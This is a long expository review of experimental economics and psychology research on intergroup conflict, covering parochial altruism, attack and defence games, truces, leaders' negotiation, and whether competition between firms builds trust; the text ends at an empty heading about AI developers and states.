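*“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) separates the wish to help one's own group from the wish to harm the other by changing an older game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. In the older game, players contribute to a single pool, and every contribution costs the contributor something, benefits her group and harms the other group. The new game adds a second pool, which benefits her group just as much but has no effect on the other group.

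In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) used a version with two groups of three and gave each player 100 units. The table shows what one unit does.

| Use of the unit | Player | Each of two team-mates | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the peaceful pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Put it in the harmful pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

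Either contribution costs the player half a unit, gives her team-mates one unit between them and, if she chooses the harmful pool, takes 1.5 units from the outsiders. Suppose that she gives each team-mate's payoff a weight of a and has a spite of s towards each outsider. If only the harmful pool exists, she contributes when

a + 1.5s > 0.5.

An altruism weight just above one half or a spite weight just above one third is enough to make her contribute, so her contribution doesn't show which she has. When she can also give to the peaceful pool, her choice between the two pools depends only on her spite weight, s, and not on how much she cares about her team-mates. Anyone with even slight spite should prefer the harmful pool, and anyone who wishes the outsiders well should avoid it.

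Most people in the 2008 experiment helped their own group and chose not to harm the other, although harming it would have cost them nothing extra. Columbus and colleagues cite later studies with the same result, including some with groups that strongly disliked each other. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 20 experiments from the United States, Europe and the Middle East. People in them contributed to both pools, but their contributions to the pool that harmed the other group were smaller and less consistent.

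Those contributions are not negligible, however. In the experiment by Columbus and colleagues, the 973 Democratic Party supporters, who faced a group of Republicans, kept 44% of their units and put 36% in the peaceful pool and 19% in the harmful one. About a third of what they gave therefore hurt Republicans without helping Democrats any more than the peaceful pool would have.

The game may also miss milder forms of hostility. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) studied football fans and party supporters. Hostility was a stronger motive when people could express it by withholding a benefit from the other group rather than by harming it, especially between groups with strong enmity.

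### Measuring the two preferences separately

Böhm, Glowacki, Rusch and Thielmann ran five studies with 1,121 participants to test the war model's assumption that altruism and parochialism are separate traits (*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*).

Earlier researchers usually compared how much a person gave to an insider and to an outsider. This comparison makes selfish people look impartial, because they give nothing to either. Böhm and colleagues instead used two sets of six choices. In the first set, participants divided money between themselves and another person, which measured altruism. In the second, their own payment was fixed and they divided the same amounts between a member of their group and an outsider, which measured parochialism.

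Someone who values outsiders' payoffs, but less than those of her own group, is already parochial in this sense, so parochialism does not require hostility. Böhm and colleagues call people weakly parochial if they favour their own group and strongly parochial if they also try to put outsiders at a disadvantage. Four combinations account for 94% of the 2,156 measurements, though some people were measured more than once.

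| | Treats both groups alike | Weakly parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish | 8% | 29% |
| Prosocial | 43% | 14% |

Strongly parochial people can therefore account for at most about 6% of the measurements. The bottom right-hand cell contains 14% of the measurements, but would contain about 26% if the two preferences were unrelated. In four of the five studies, more altruistic people favoured their own group less, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the preferences are separable, and people do differ on both. But parochial altruists, who do all the fighting in the war model, are rarer in these samples than expected by chance.

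### Football fans and American partisans

In one of the studies, 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two fiercely rival German clubs, played the older game, which has no peaceful pool, with 10 tokens each. Fans who scored ten points higher on the altruism scale gave an average of 0.8 more tokens to the conflict, and those who scored ten points higher on parochialism gave 0.6 more. The two preferences together predicted contributions better than either did alone, but even with age and gender included, they explained only 12% of the variation.

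Another study offered 425 American Democrats and Republicans both the peaceful and the harmful pool. Altruism and parochialism again predicted contributions to the harmful pool, but the statistical model explained just 4% of the variation, compared with 21% for the peaceful pool. An increase in altruism was associated with about four times as large an increase in contributions to the peaceful pool as to the harmful one. So altruistic people will join a conflict when it is the only way to help their group, but they mostly choose a peaceful way when one is available.

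Columbus and colleagues found no significant link between concern for fellow Democrats and harm to Republicans, but participants who disliked Republicans more did more harm. Those who valued Republicans' payoffs one standard deviation less than average put about 22 units in the harmful pool, compared with 17 for those one standard deviation above average.

Yet the average participant valued Republicans' payoffs positively. By the calculation above, someone with that preference should never use the harmful pool, so a settled wish to hurt outsiders can't be the only reason people used it.

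### Fear of being attacked

People may harm outsiders because they expect to be harmed first. Columbus and colleagues call this parochial reciprocity. They told participants that the Republicans' harmful contributions would take effect only half the time, at random, and asked for a separate decision for each case.

Participants put 22.5 units in the harmful pool when the Republicans could hurt them and 16.6 when they couldn't. In the first case, participants who expected more harm from the Republicans also did more harm themselves. In the second, this link was not statistically significant.

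Fear therefore explains part of the harm, but almost three quarters of it remained when the Republicans were powerless. The Republicans had still made a decision in that case, so some participants may have been punishing them for their intentions. Participants' choices were more closely linked to what they expected from fellow Democrats than to what they expected from Republicans. Those who expected little harm from their own side contributed about 13 units to the harmful pool, and those who expected a lot contributed 27. Participants may have wanted to match what they expected their group to do, but those who had already decided to do harm may also have assumed that others would do the same. Measuring beliefs alone cannot show which explanation is right.

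Weisel and Zultan (2016), in *Social motives in intergroup conflict*, give clearer evidence that threat matters, because they varied who could harm whom. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994) had found that people cooperated with their group about twice as much when it was in conflict with another. Such a conflict exposes people to harm from the other group and lets them harm it. Weisel and Zultan found that behaviour depended on whether the other group could harm the participants, but not on whether the participants could affect the other group.

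### Attackers and defenders

In most contest experiments, participants attack and defend with the same effort. *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) separated the two by making one group the attacker and the other the defender.

In the version with one person on each side, an attacker and a defender each start with 10 units and decide how many to spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, each keeps what they did not spend. In the group version, members pool their spending.

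De Dreu and colleagues found that attacks are harder to coordinate than defence and so succeed less often. They report the same pattern for group-hunting predators, companies and nation states. They suggest that evolution and culture may have favoured the ability to cooperate in defence rather than in conquest.

The rules of the game could produce some of this difference even if people have no special capacity for defence. Someone who chooses not to attack keeps all 10 units, whereas a defender who spends nothing loses all 10 to an attacker who spends one. A tie also counts as a successful defence. Self-interest alone therefore gives people a strong reason to defend themselves. Attacking doesn't prove spite either, since a successful attacker gets the defender's money.

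Attacks seem to depend more on organisation and circumstances than defence does. In experiments reviewed by De Dreu and colleagues in 2022, people contributed more to attacks after a bonding ritual, after receiving oxytocin (a hormone involved in attachment), or when they could punish free-riders. Attacks also became more intense and more successful when resources that people kept might be destroyed at random. This risk did not increase spending on defence.

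The defensive motive is a problem for the idea that people fight outsiders without expecting anything in return. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism: does it explain modern human group psychology?*, reviewed laboratory evidence on three implications of that idea:

- **People help their own group unconditionally.** Experiments gave no support for this.
- **People attack other groups at a cost to themselves, without seeking an advantage or revenge.** The evidence was mostly negative.
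- **People who cooperate more within their group are also more aggressive towards others.** The evidence was mixed.

The researchers warn that it is too early to say whether selection between groups produced parochial altruism. Their findings are evidence against a fixed urge to attack outsiders, but people may still have evolved a tendency to defend their group when it seems to be in danger.

### Competing harder against insiders

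In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people compete more fiercely with members of their own group than with outsiders. They had predicted the opposite, which might be expected if people like their own group more.

In the main study, 12,863 people from 51 countries played the one-against-one version of the attacker and defender game. Each made 27 decisions in each role: one against a compatriot, one against a stranger of unknown nationality and 25 against people from other countries. They spent about 0.35 units more on attacking a compatriot than on attacking anyone else, and 0.28 units more on defending themselves against one. These differences are small, since players had 10 units to spend, but they went in the same direction in every country. People also spent more against opponents from nearby or culturally similar countries.

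In Kenya, 552 members of different ethnic communities faced opponents from their own community and from others. They spent more on defence against their own community than against others, but their spending on attack did not differ statistically significantly. The pattern was the same between the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict, as between the Kamba and the Luhya, whose relations have been more peaceful.

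Biologists call a similar pattern in other species the "nasty neighbour" effect, in which animals compete harder with neighbours than with more distant animals. Romano and colleagues found that the effect emerges in people when they think resources within their group are scarce. This fits the point that selection on relative success favours less effort for the group when people compete mainly with those they live among.

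People can show this effect without disliking their compatriots. In another British sample, participants entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners and returned more to them, but also spent more on attacking them. Favouritism in the trust game did not predict how the same person behaved in the attack game.

People competed in these contests as individuals, not on behalf of a group, so the results don't show that a British team would fight harder against another British team than against a French one. But they do count against a general tendency to compete more fiercely with outsiders, which a 2022 review by De Dreu and colleagues, including Romano and Gross, had reported.

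### Living near an enemy

Choi and Bowles's model predicts that both altruism and parochialism become more common during long periods of conflict. Böhm and colleagues tested this with 111 men of the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia whose members regularly take part in cattle raids and battles with neighbouring groups. Sixty-one lived near the border with Kenya, where an earlier researcher had recorded nine raids and 15 deaths in 18 months. The other 50 lived several days' walk from the neighbouring groups, in an area with no recorded raids or deaths in that period. In the previous six months, 54% of the border men had taken part in conflict, compared with 16% of the others.

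The border men were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom (p = 0.038) but not more parochial. The parochialism result is hard to interpret because 100 of the 111 men were weakly parochial, which left little room for a difference. Men who lived far from the enemy may also have seen the conflict as just as serious. The difference in altruism doesn't prove that conflict made the men more generous, since men in the two areas could have differed for other reasons.

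Another study therefore looked at how serious people think a conflict is. Böhm and colleagues asked 236 Americans to rank five pairs of groups by how much conflict they saw between them: men and women, meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights. They then measured each person's preferences for the pairs that person had ranked highest and lowest.

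The same people were more parochial when they saw more conflict, but no more or less altruistic. This fits poorly with the war model, in which a person is either parochial or tolerant towards every other group. In the Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025), Rusch and Thielmann suggest that someone could be xenophobic towards another nationality and yet favour members of another religion. The differences they measured were much milder, with average scores of 18.5 for the pair of groups with the most conflict and 21.2 for the pair with the least (lower scores mean more parochialism). The pairs also differed in many ways besides conflict.

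### Donations during the pandemic

A crisis can increase favouritism even when there is no human enemy. *Do crises increase parochial behavior?* (Jaimovich, Smith and Xu, 2026) examined donations in England during the Covid pandemic. Donations to charities that worked only locally rose 24.5% above their previous trend, compared with 15.9% for charities that worked more widely.

They also studied the accounts of more than 60,000 donors, who gave an average of 17% of their donations to local charities. This share rose by only 0.4 percentage points, and the increase came from areas with high Covid death rates. Donors there also became slightly less likely than others to respond to appeals for disasters abroad.

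The shift had largely reversed by the pandemic's second year, as deaths fell. Jaimovich and colleagues argue that a lasting change in preferences, of the kind Choi and Bowles suggest, would not have faded so quickly. They think people were responding to greater need around them, or at least to a greater awareness of it.

In their model, this could happen even if need rises equally everywhere. Suppose a donor gives R times as much to the local charity as to a charity in any other area. If a crisis makes need seem more urgent everywhere by a factor of 1 + k, the ratio becomes R^(1 + k). At k = 0.5, a donor who used to give the local charity four times as much as each of the others would give it eight times as much as each of them, although her attachment to each place had not changed. A donor with no local bias has R = 1 and would still give equally to every area.

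## Talking within groups and talking between them

In most of the contests described so far, people could not talk to each other, so they had to guess what their team-mates would contribute and could not propose a truce to the other side. When experimenters add a chat window, the effect depends on who can use it. Team-mates can agree to stop free-riding, which moves their group's spending from the Nash level towards the coordinated level, while members of rival groups can agree to spend less.

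Talk that makes both groups better organised can leave everyone poorer, but it also makes a truce more valuable. In the earlier example of four against four, with a prize of 100 for each winner, a truce gains each member 25 if each group would otherwise coordinate its spending, but only 6.25 if members would otherwise spend at the Nash level.

### Contests that depend on the weakest effort

In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) studied a contest in which each group is only as strong as its least active member. Students at Purdue University competed in groups of three against the same rivals for 30 rounds. In each round everyone received 60 francs, the experiment's currency, and each member of the winning group received another 60. Some groups could not communicate, while members of other groups could send each other anonymous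 messages before every round.

Silent groups can settle at any contribution from 0 to 15 francs per member. Theory predicts that groups whose members can talk will coordinate on 15.

Members of talking groups contributed an average of 20.1 francs, compared with 11.2 in silent groups. Talking improved coordination, reducing the amount each member wasted above their group's lowest contribution from 2.9 francs to 1.3. But both competing groups contributed more and their chances of winning stayed even, so a member's expected gain from a round fell from 18.8 francs to 9.9. The lowest contribution in a talking group averaged 18.9 francs, above the coordinated level. Against a rival with that minimum, a group's members would have gained most by contributing about 14.8 each.

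Talking between the groups had the opposite effect. Competition became less destructive and payoffs rose.

### When only one group can talk

In the follow-up *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015) let only one of the two groups talk. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiment.

| Who could talk within their group | Lowest contribution in the group | Average contribution | Expected gain per member |
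|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 8.3 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| One group: its own results | 13.6 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| One group: its silent rival's results | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Both groups | 18.9 | 20.1 | 9.9 |

Silent groups behaved much the same whether or not their rivals could talk. Talking groups with silent rivals spent nearly the best amount for their members, which is about 14.2 against a rival spending 8.9. Talk made groups overspend only when their rivals could talk too, so better coordination alone cannot explain the high spending in those contests.

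### Why groups choose to talk

The follow-up also tested whether groups would choose to talk. Another 72 students played ten silent rounds, then voted on whether to open a chat within their group for the next ten, and voted again before the last ten. Opening a chat required a unanimous vote, but 17 of the 24 groups opened one the first time and 20 the second. Their contributions and payoffs were similar to those of groups given a chat without a vote.

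In theory, a group never loses by talking, whatever its rival does. Suppose two silent groups contribute 8 francs per member, so that each member expects to gain 22. If one of the groups can talk, it can agree on 14, and its members then expect about 24. Now suppose the rival can talk and always gives its best reply. A silent group that contributes x per member expects

√(60x) − x,

which is never more than 15, the amount it would expect if it talked too. As Cason and colleagues point out, the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

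The measured payoffs support only part of this argument. Groups clearly earned more when neither side talked than when both did. Talking groups earned more than silent ones against a silent rival (22.7 compared with 18.8, p = 0.34) and less against a talking rival (9.9 compared with 12.0, p = 0.60), but both differences could easily be due to chance. The theory assumes that talking groups respond in whatever way earns their members most, but they stopped doing so when both sides talked.

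So money is probably not the only reason for the votes. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may like to talk, want to strengthen their group's identity, or care about winning. One participant wrote, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning". When both groups could talk, members urged each other to raise their effort in a third of the chats and to lower it in 23%. Members contributed more after messages urging more effort and less after messages urging less, although some may have decided what to do before they wrote.

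People may also have wanted to earn more than their rivals. A talking group could expect to earn 10.7 francs more per member than a silent rival, while two groups that both talked or both stayed silent earned the same on average. For anyone who cares only about the lead, talking is better whatever the other group does. The same motive raises effort in Konrad and Morath's model. It also fits the second vote, in which all four groups that switched to talking had earned less than their opponents in the previous ten rounds. Only one of the 17 groups that had already talked gave it up. Its members had been contributing almost 28 francs each, more than their rivals, and had still lost 60% of the time.

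### When efforts add up

One might expect talking to work less well when a group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, because a member can promise to contribute and then free-ride. In a weakest-effort contest, by contrast, an agreement to contribute 15 each is self-enforcing.

According to Sheremeta, Bornstein (1992) and Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012) found that talk within groups increased cooperation among their members, and that talk between groups could reduce the conflict. In contests of three against five, Zhang found that groups whose members could talk contributed about as much as groups that had to decide unanimously. People therefore seem to keep many of the promises they make to team-mates, even when they could earn more by breaking them.

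More effort is harmful only when it produces nothing of value. Cason and colleagues mention an earlier team tournament in which talk within teams also raised effort, but payoffs rose too.

### Advice from a manager

A group can also coordinate through someone who advises its members. *The Impact of Management Incentives in Intergroup Contests* (Eisenkopf, 2013) added managers who could advise their groups but could not spend, punish or reward. Groups of two competed for ten rounds for a prize of 1,000 points per member, so the Nash level of spending was 250 points per group and the coordinated level was 500. In each round the manager wrote to both members, chatted with each separately, and recommended an amount for each to contribute. The members could not talk directly to each other.

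Some managers received a fixed payment. The others competed with the rival group's manager for a bonus. "Hawks" were more likely to win it if their group outspent its rival, and "doves" were more likely to win it if their group spent less. Groups with hawks spent the most and groups with doves the least. Members followed the manager's recommendations more closely when the manager received a fixed payment, presumably because they had less reason to suspect the advice.

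Group members had good reason to suspect a dove, who did best when her own group lost. If only one group had followed a dove's advice, it would have given its rival an advantage. But Eisenkopf always matched doves with doves and hawks with hawks, so two groups with doves could both hold back without any contact between them. The experiment shows that incentives for managers on both sides can reduce spending, but not that one group would benefit from hiring a dove while its rival had a hawk.

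Eisenkopf concludes that managers' incentives shape how much groups spend, but Heine and Riedl (2025), in *Let's (Not) Escalate This!*, describe the same study as finding no strong difference between the incentive schemes.

### Leaders who negotiate

Heine and Riedl let the leaders of rival groups talk to each other. At Maastricht University, 360 people competed in groups of four, most of them for 15 rounds. Each person received 120 tokens a round, and a win was worth 1,920 tokens to the group. In four of the five versions of the experiment, one randomly chosen member of each group contributed first, and the other members saw the amount before deciding what to contribute.

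In theory, self-interested leaders who share the prize equally would contribute nothing and let the others make up the difference. In the experiment, followers contributed more when their leader contributed more. Having a leader therefore tended to increase spending, as talk within a group does.

In some versions, the two leaders could also chat privately for 45 seconds before each round. This reduced spending when the winners shared the prize equally, but not when the leader received the whole prize and could divide it as she liked. These leaders gave larger shares to followers who had contributed more.

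The two versions may have differed because of how followers responded to the leaders' agreement. Under equal sharing, a leader who kept to a truce contributed little, and her followers tended to copy her. When the leader controlled the prize, followers, who supplied most of the tokens, could still hope to earn a larger share by contributing more, so a truce between leaders did less to restrain them. Each side also learned only the other group's total contribution, which would make it hard to tell whether a leader had broken her word or her followers had ignored it.

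### Why some truces hold

The rules of the contest determine whether a single member can break a truce. When a group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, one member can profitably break a complete truce by contributing one token. In a weakest-effort contest she cannot, because her group's strength stays at zero until every member contributes. A complete truce is therefore an equilibrium in such a contest, even in a single round.

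Private talk within each group can undo this protection by letting members plan to break a truce that talk between the groups made possible. In Cason and colleagues' contest, a member expects to gain 30 francs from a complete truce, in which nobody contributes. If her group secretly agreed to contribute one franc each, its members would win for certain and gain 59 francs each.

When efforts add up, a truce needs some other support, such as the prospect of future rounds. Suppose that groups of four keep a truce until somebody breaks it and then fight in every later round. A member gets 50 a round from the truce and almost 100 in the round when she breaks it. If f is what she expects per round once the fighting starts, she does better by keeping the truce when the chance of another round is at least

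50 / (100 − f).

At the Nash level f is 43.75, so the chance of another round must be at least 89% for peace to hold. At the coordinated level f is 25, and a chance of 67% is enough. Groups that would fight each other harder can therefore keep the peace more easily, because they have more to lose. For groups of n that would return to the Nash level, the threshold is 2n/(2n + 1), which approaches 100% as groups grow.

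This support disappears among self-interested players who know which round is the last. They have no reason to keep the truce in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. By the same reasoning, there should have been no fining in Nottingham. Yet leaders in Maastricht reduced spending by talking, although members' efforts were added together and the participants knew their contest would end. Either the leaders did not reason so far ahead, or they gave some weight to keeping a promise.

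### Payments, mediators and binding agreements

A truce would be safer if people could pay for it or commit themselves to it. Sheremeta's 2015 review lists several methods that have reduced conflict between individuals, including communication, side-payments, costly commitments, mediation and devices that help the two sides coordinate. When he wrote it, communication was the only one that researchers had tested between groups.

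Going by the basic model, side-payments, in which one side gives up the contest in return for money, would be harder to arrange between groups than between individuals. When two individuals compete for a prize of 100, each expects 25 from fighting, so any payment between 25 and 75 makes both better off. In groups of four at the Nash level, each member expects 43.75 from fighting, so the payment has to be between 43.75 and 56.25 per person. If the groups would otherwise fight at the coordinated level, the range is again 25 to 75.

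Someone must also pay for the settlement. Every member of the group that keeps the prize benefits, including those who contribute nothing, so buying peace creates a new free-riding problem. Talking within the group could help its members raise the money, just as it helps them raise money for a fight.

Groups may also agree to ally against a common opponent. Sheremeta describes an experiment in which defenders who formed an alliance earned more and suffered fewer successful attacks, although the model had predicted more successful attacks. In another experiment, less competitive people were more willing to join alliances, but the alliances that people chose to form generated more effort than those the experimenters assigned.

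## Competition between firms and cooperation inside them

When members of each group in Cason and colleagues' contests could talk among themselves, they coordinated better but ended up poorer, because their effort only decided who got the prize. In competition between firms, much of what employees do to beat a rival also makes something customers want, so better organisation inside the firms can leave people richer overall.

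### Picking oranges for a bonus

In 1993, Ido Erev and colleagues reported an experiment in an orange grove. Sheremeta considers it arguably the first to study a naturally occurring group contest. They paid some pickers for the oranges they picked themselves and gave others an equal share of their team's earnings. In a third arrangement, pickers received a bonus if their team picked more than another team.

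Competition between teams raised output by 35%. Output also tended to rise over time when teams competed, but it tended to fall when teams divided their earnings equally without competing and when people were paid for their own oranges. Free-riding could explain the fall in the teams, but not among people paid individually. They may have grown tired or bored, in which case competition may have helped partly by making the work more interesting. A 2001 laboratory experiment by Frans van Dijk and colleagues, in which people also did real work, had similar results.

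A bonus for the winning team changes what members can earn, and it may also change how much they care about the result. Bornstein and Erev (1994) review three experiments on competition between groups in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*. They conclude from the third that the extra cooperation is due at least partly to motivation, not only to the change in payoffs.

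The oranges make this contest different from a lottery contest over a fixed prize. Suppose that each unit of effort costs its owner 1 and produces fruit worth b to the owner of the grove. Someone receives the prize whatever happens, so the effort of the two groups changes everybody's combined wealth by

(b − 1) · (X + Y).

In most of the contests described so far, b was zero. In the earlier four-against-four example, the groups together spend 50 units at the Nash level and 200 at the coordinated level, and all of it is lost. If b is 1.5, the same effort produces net gains of 25 and 100. Overcoming free-riding in both groups then benefits everyone taken together, at least until pickers are so tired that the fruit from another hour isn't worth the effort.

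### How cooperative norms could spread between firms

The orange pickers were responding to a bonus. Over a longer period, competition could also change which norms are common, through cultural group selection. In Prosocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains how this might work among firms.

Firms differ in how willingly their employees help one another and work hard when nobody is checking. A firm whose employees cooperate well can produce more efficiently, so when competition is strong it is more likely to survive, while less cooperative firms lose business or close. Successful firms grow and hire new employees, who learn how people there behave. Other firms copy the successful firms' management and working practices. Henrich adds that people who spend their days among cooperative colleagues may become more trusting of strangers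 outside work.

A small example shows which of these steps matter most. Firms A and B each employ 100 people, of whom 80 cooperate in A and 40 in B. Through competition, half of B's staff, including 20 of its 40 cooperators, move to A, so A grows to 150 employees and B shrinks to 50.

| What happens next | Cooperative employees in A | Cooperative employees in B | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
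| Newcomers to A keep their old habits | 67% | 40% | 60% |
| Newcomers become as cooperative as A's other employees | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| B also copies A and closes half the gap | 80% | 60% | 75% |

In the first row, 60% of people overall are still cooperative, as at the start. The more cooperative firm has won, but the same 200 people are still working and behaving as before. Competition between firms spreads the norm only if people change their behaviour, whereas in Choi and Bowles's war model the winners' children replace the losers, so conquest changes the population even if nobody learns anything.

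Cultural selection can also be much faster. The quickest switch from peace to war in Choi and Bowles's simulations took nearly 200 generations, while a firm can adopt a new way of working in months. If a firm goes bankrupt, its employees can look for other jobs.

Cooperative employees can leave a firm full of idlers, which may widen the differences between firms. But idlers would also like to join a firm where colleagues will do their work for them, so a cooperative firm has to choose its recruits carefully, train them or dismiss those who contribute nothing. If free-riding spread and lowered the share of cooperative employees in both firms by ten percentage points, it would cancel the whole gain in the second row of the table.

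### Trust in competitive industries

The economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele tested the idea in *The origins of human prosociality*, published in *Science Advances* in 2018. They measured trust with a standard survey question, in which respondents say whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful in dealing with people. They reasoned that the answers would reflect how cooperative respondents find the people around them.

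The researchers first compared American industries. According to Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018), they measured an industry's competitiveness by the share of its sales that went to firms outside the largest 50. Employees in more competitive industries were more trusting. In an earlier paper, *Doux Commerces*, van Ypersele and Francois put the difference at about 5% for an increase of one standard deviation in competitiveness, after allowing for income, education, age, religion and other characteristics.

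*Competition builds trust*, a VoxEU column on the researchers' earlier work, reports that neither trusting people choosing competitive industries nor differences in workplace size, unionisation or supervision explained the link between competition and trust. People who had worked in competitive sectors for longer were also more trusting, as one would expect if the work itself had changed them.

Banking reforms provide a stronger test. American states used to limit banks' growth and stop them from crossing state lines. When states lifted these restrictions, firms could borrow more easily, new companies opened and more old ones closed. The states acted in different years, usually because of local politics, so researchers could compare how trust changed as competition increased at different times. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2011), in *Competition Builds Trust*, had already used the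 reforms to argue that competition causes trust.

The 2018 study used survey answers from 1973 to 1994. About ten years after deregulation, the share of people who trusted others was on average more than 12 percentage points higher in the states that had deregulated.

This is a very large effect for a change in banking law. The timing makes it unlikely that the result just reflects permanent differences between states. But besides increasing competition, cheaper credit can raise incomes and help people buy homes or start businesses, and any of these could affect trust. Evidence that the number of firms opening and closing rose at the same time supports competition as the explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

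Francois and colleagues therefore also used German surveys that followed the same people from 2003 to 2013, with data on competition in 50 industries. When people moved from an industry shared by three firms to one shared by four, they became about four percentage points more likely to call most people trustworthy. Trust fell on average after moves to less competitive industries, and changed little among people who stayed in their industry or moved to a similarly competitive one. Even if a good new job makes people more trusting, that alone would not explain why trust fell after moves to less competitive industries.

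The German results follow the same individuals over time, so they cannot be due to trusting people having always worked in competitive industries. They show workers adjusting to a new environment, which is one step in cultural group selection. But the same adjustment would occur if managers everywhere had responded to competition by encouraging teamwork, without any uncooperative firm closing or anyone copying a rival.

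The American timing doesn't settle this either. Trust rose almost in step with competition, which suggests that some people responded directly, since it takes time for firms to fail and for others to copy the survivors. Trust was still higher a decade later, which fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to measure norms inside individual firms, then track which firms survived, whom they hired and what others copied from them. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, took more direct measurements among Kenyan pastoralists, recording their beliefs about norms and testing whether they were more willing to cooperate with members of culturally similar groups.

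### The same game with and without a rival

Francois and colleagues also ran an experiment in France with two versions of a public-goods game, each played in pairs by 20 people. In each of 19 rounds, players received €10 and had a new partner. The experimenters increased the pair's total contribution by half and split it equally between the two players. Each euro contributed therefore gave both players 75 cents, so each player earned most by contributing nothing, although the pair earned most when both contributed everything.

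In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another, randomly chosen pair. Otherwise, both members lost their contributions.

In the ordinary version, contributions averaged just over €2 in the first round and then declined. With competition, they began about twice as high and did not decline. Players in the competitive version also reported more trust afterwards. They had contributed more after seeing rivals do well. Francois and colleagues interpret this as imitation of successful groups, which is also how cooperative norms might spread between firms.

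Darwinian Business quotes an objection from Oliver Scott Curry, who argued that almost any theory of cooperation predicts more of it when it pays better. The game's payoffs support his objection. If everybody contributes c euros, each person ends the round with 10 + c/2 euros. Someone who contributes less drops her pair below its rival, so she loses her share of the pool and keeps at most €10. Contributing more than the others doesn't benefit her either. Every common level of contribution from zero to €10 is therefore an equilibrium for players who care only about money. A self-interested player who expects rivals to contribute more has a reason to match them, so an increase in her contribution doesn't prove that she has imitated a norm.

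In reply to Curry, Tim Waring argued that selection between human groups can act quickly because people learn their behaviour from one another. That makes cultural group selection possible among firms, but the experiment would have given much the same results without such selection.

The competitive rule encouraged higher contributions, but these did not necessarily make the players richer, because the rule also destroyed the losing pair's product. Suppose two rival pairs contribute €9 and €7, an average of €4 a person. The first pair receives €13.50 and the second nothing, so the four players finish with €37.50 between them, less than the €40 they started with. If they had contributed only €2 each in the ordinary version, they would have finished with €44.

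*A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* describes a rule that avoids this loss. Every team keeps what it produces, and the team that contributed least pays the team that contributed most a fixed amount for each unit of the difference. In the French game, a payment of 60 cents per euro would give each member of a pair 30 cents for every euro she added to its lead. With the usual 75 cents from the pool, she would get back €1.05 for each euro, so even a selfish player would contribute everything, whatever the others did. If everyone did, the teams would tie and nobody would pay. In the paper's experiment, a well-chosen rate brought contributions almost to the best possible level.

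### Winning by other means

A payment for being ahead also rewards people for holding others back. Under the 60-cent rule, a player who could secretly reduce the rival pair's contributions by a euro would gain 30 cents, the same as she gets for the lead when she contributes a euro herself. She would profit from any such sabotage that cost her less than 30 cents, although it would destroy €1.50 of the rivals' product. Orange pickers could also win by hiding the other team's ladders. The case for competition between teams therefore depends on how easily they can interfere with each other, and firms offer opportunities for sabotage that the French players lacked.

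Market competition can also reward cheating. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* contrasts the view that competition encourages reliable behaviour, because people deal with each other repeatedly and value their reputations, with the view that it weakens moral restraint by making people think mainly about gain. The paper concludes that the result depends on the institutions around the market. It cites an experiment in which competition among the people asking to be trusted largely solved the trust problem when others had even minimal information about their past behaviour. But where customers cannot detect a fraud, employees who cooperate well may be better at hiding it, and competition could then favour a firm whose employees are honest only with each other.

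It also matters whether employees compete with one another. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game that measures both trust and trustworthiness. Players were more trusting than usual when competing either within their own group or with other groups. But those competing within their own group were less trustworthy than those competing with other groups or not competing at all. A firm that faces strong rivals and also sets its employees against each other might therefore have employees who are more trusting but treat one another worse.

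The study also illustrates a weakness of trust surveys, since people's trust can rise while their trustworthiness falls. Answers about whether "most people" can be trusted are an even less direct measure of how someone treats colleagues. The survey results of Francois and colleagues would be stronger evidence of cooperation if records of what employees did, such as helping a colleague without being paid for it, showed the same pattern.

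The survey question is useful for studying hostility, however, because it asks about trust in people in general. If competition between firms made people loyal to colleagues and hostile to everyone else, they would probably become warier of people in general, but they became more trusting. In the Swiss army experiments, by contrast, competition for a bonus made officers punish members of other platoons. The difference may be that employees see less of their rivals and could one day work with them. The survey still cannot rule out hostility towards a particular rival firm.

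Research on markets in general also links them with better treatment of strangers. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* cites work by Henrich and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People from communities more integrated into markets behaved more generously. A later study found only weak support for the link. Buying and selling among strangers also differs from working for a firm with strong competitors.

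Managers may still be tempted to create hostility if they think it will make employees work harder. Darwinian Business suggests that firms could build cooperation by pointing to threats from competitors, but warns that leaders can use an outside threat to manipulate people. Exaggerating a threat might make a team work harder for a while, but it could also persuade its members that sabotage or deceit is justified.

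## AI developers and states as competing coalitions

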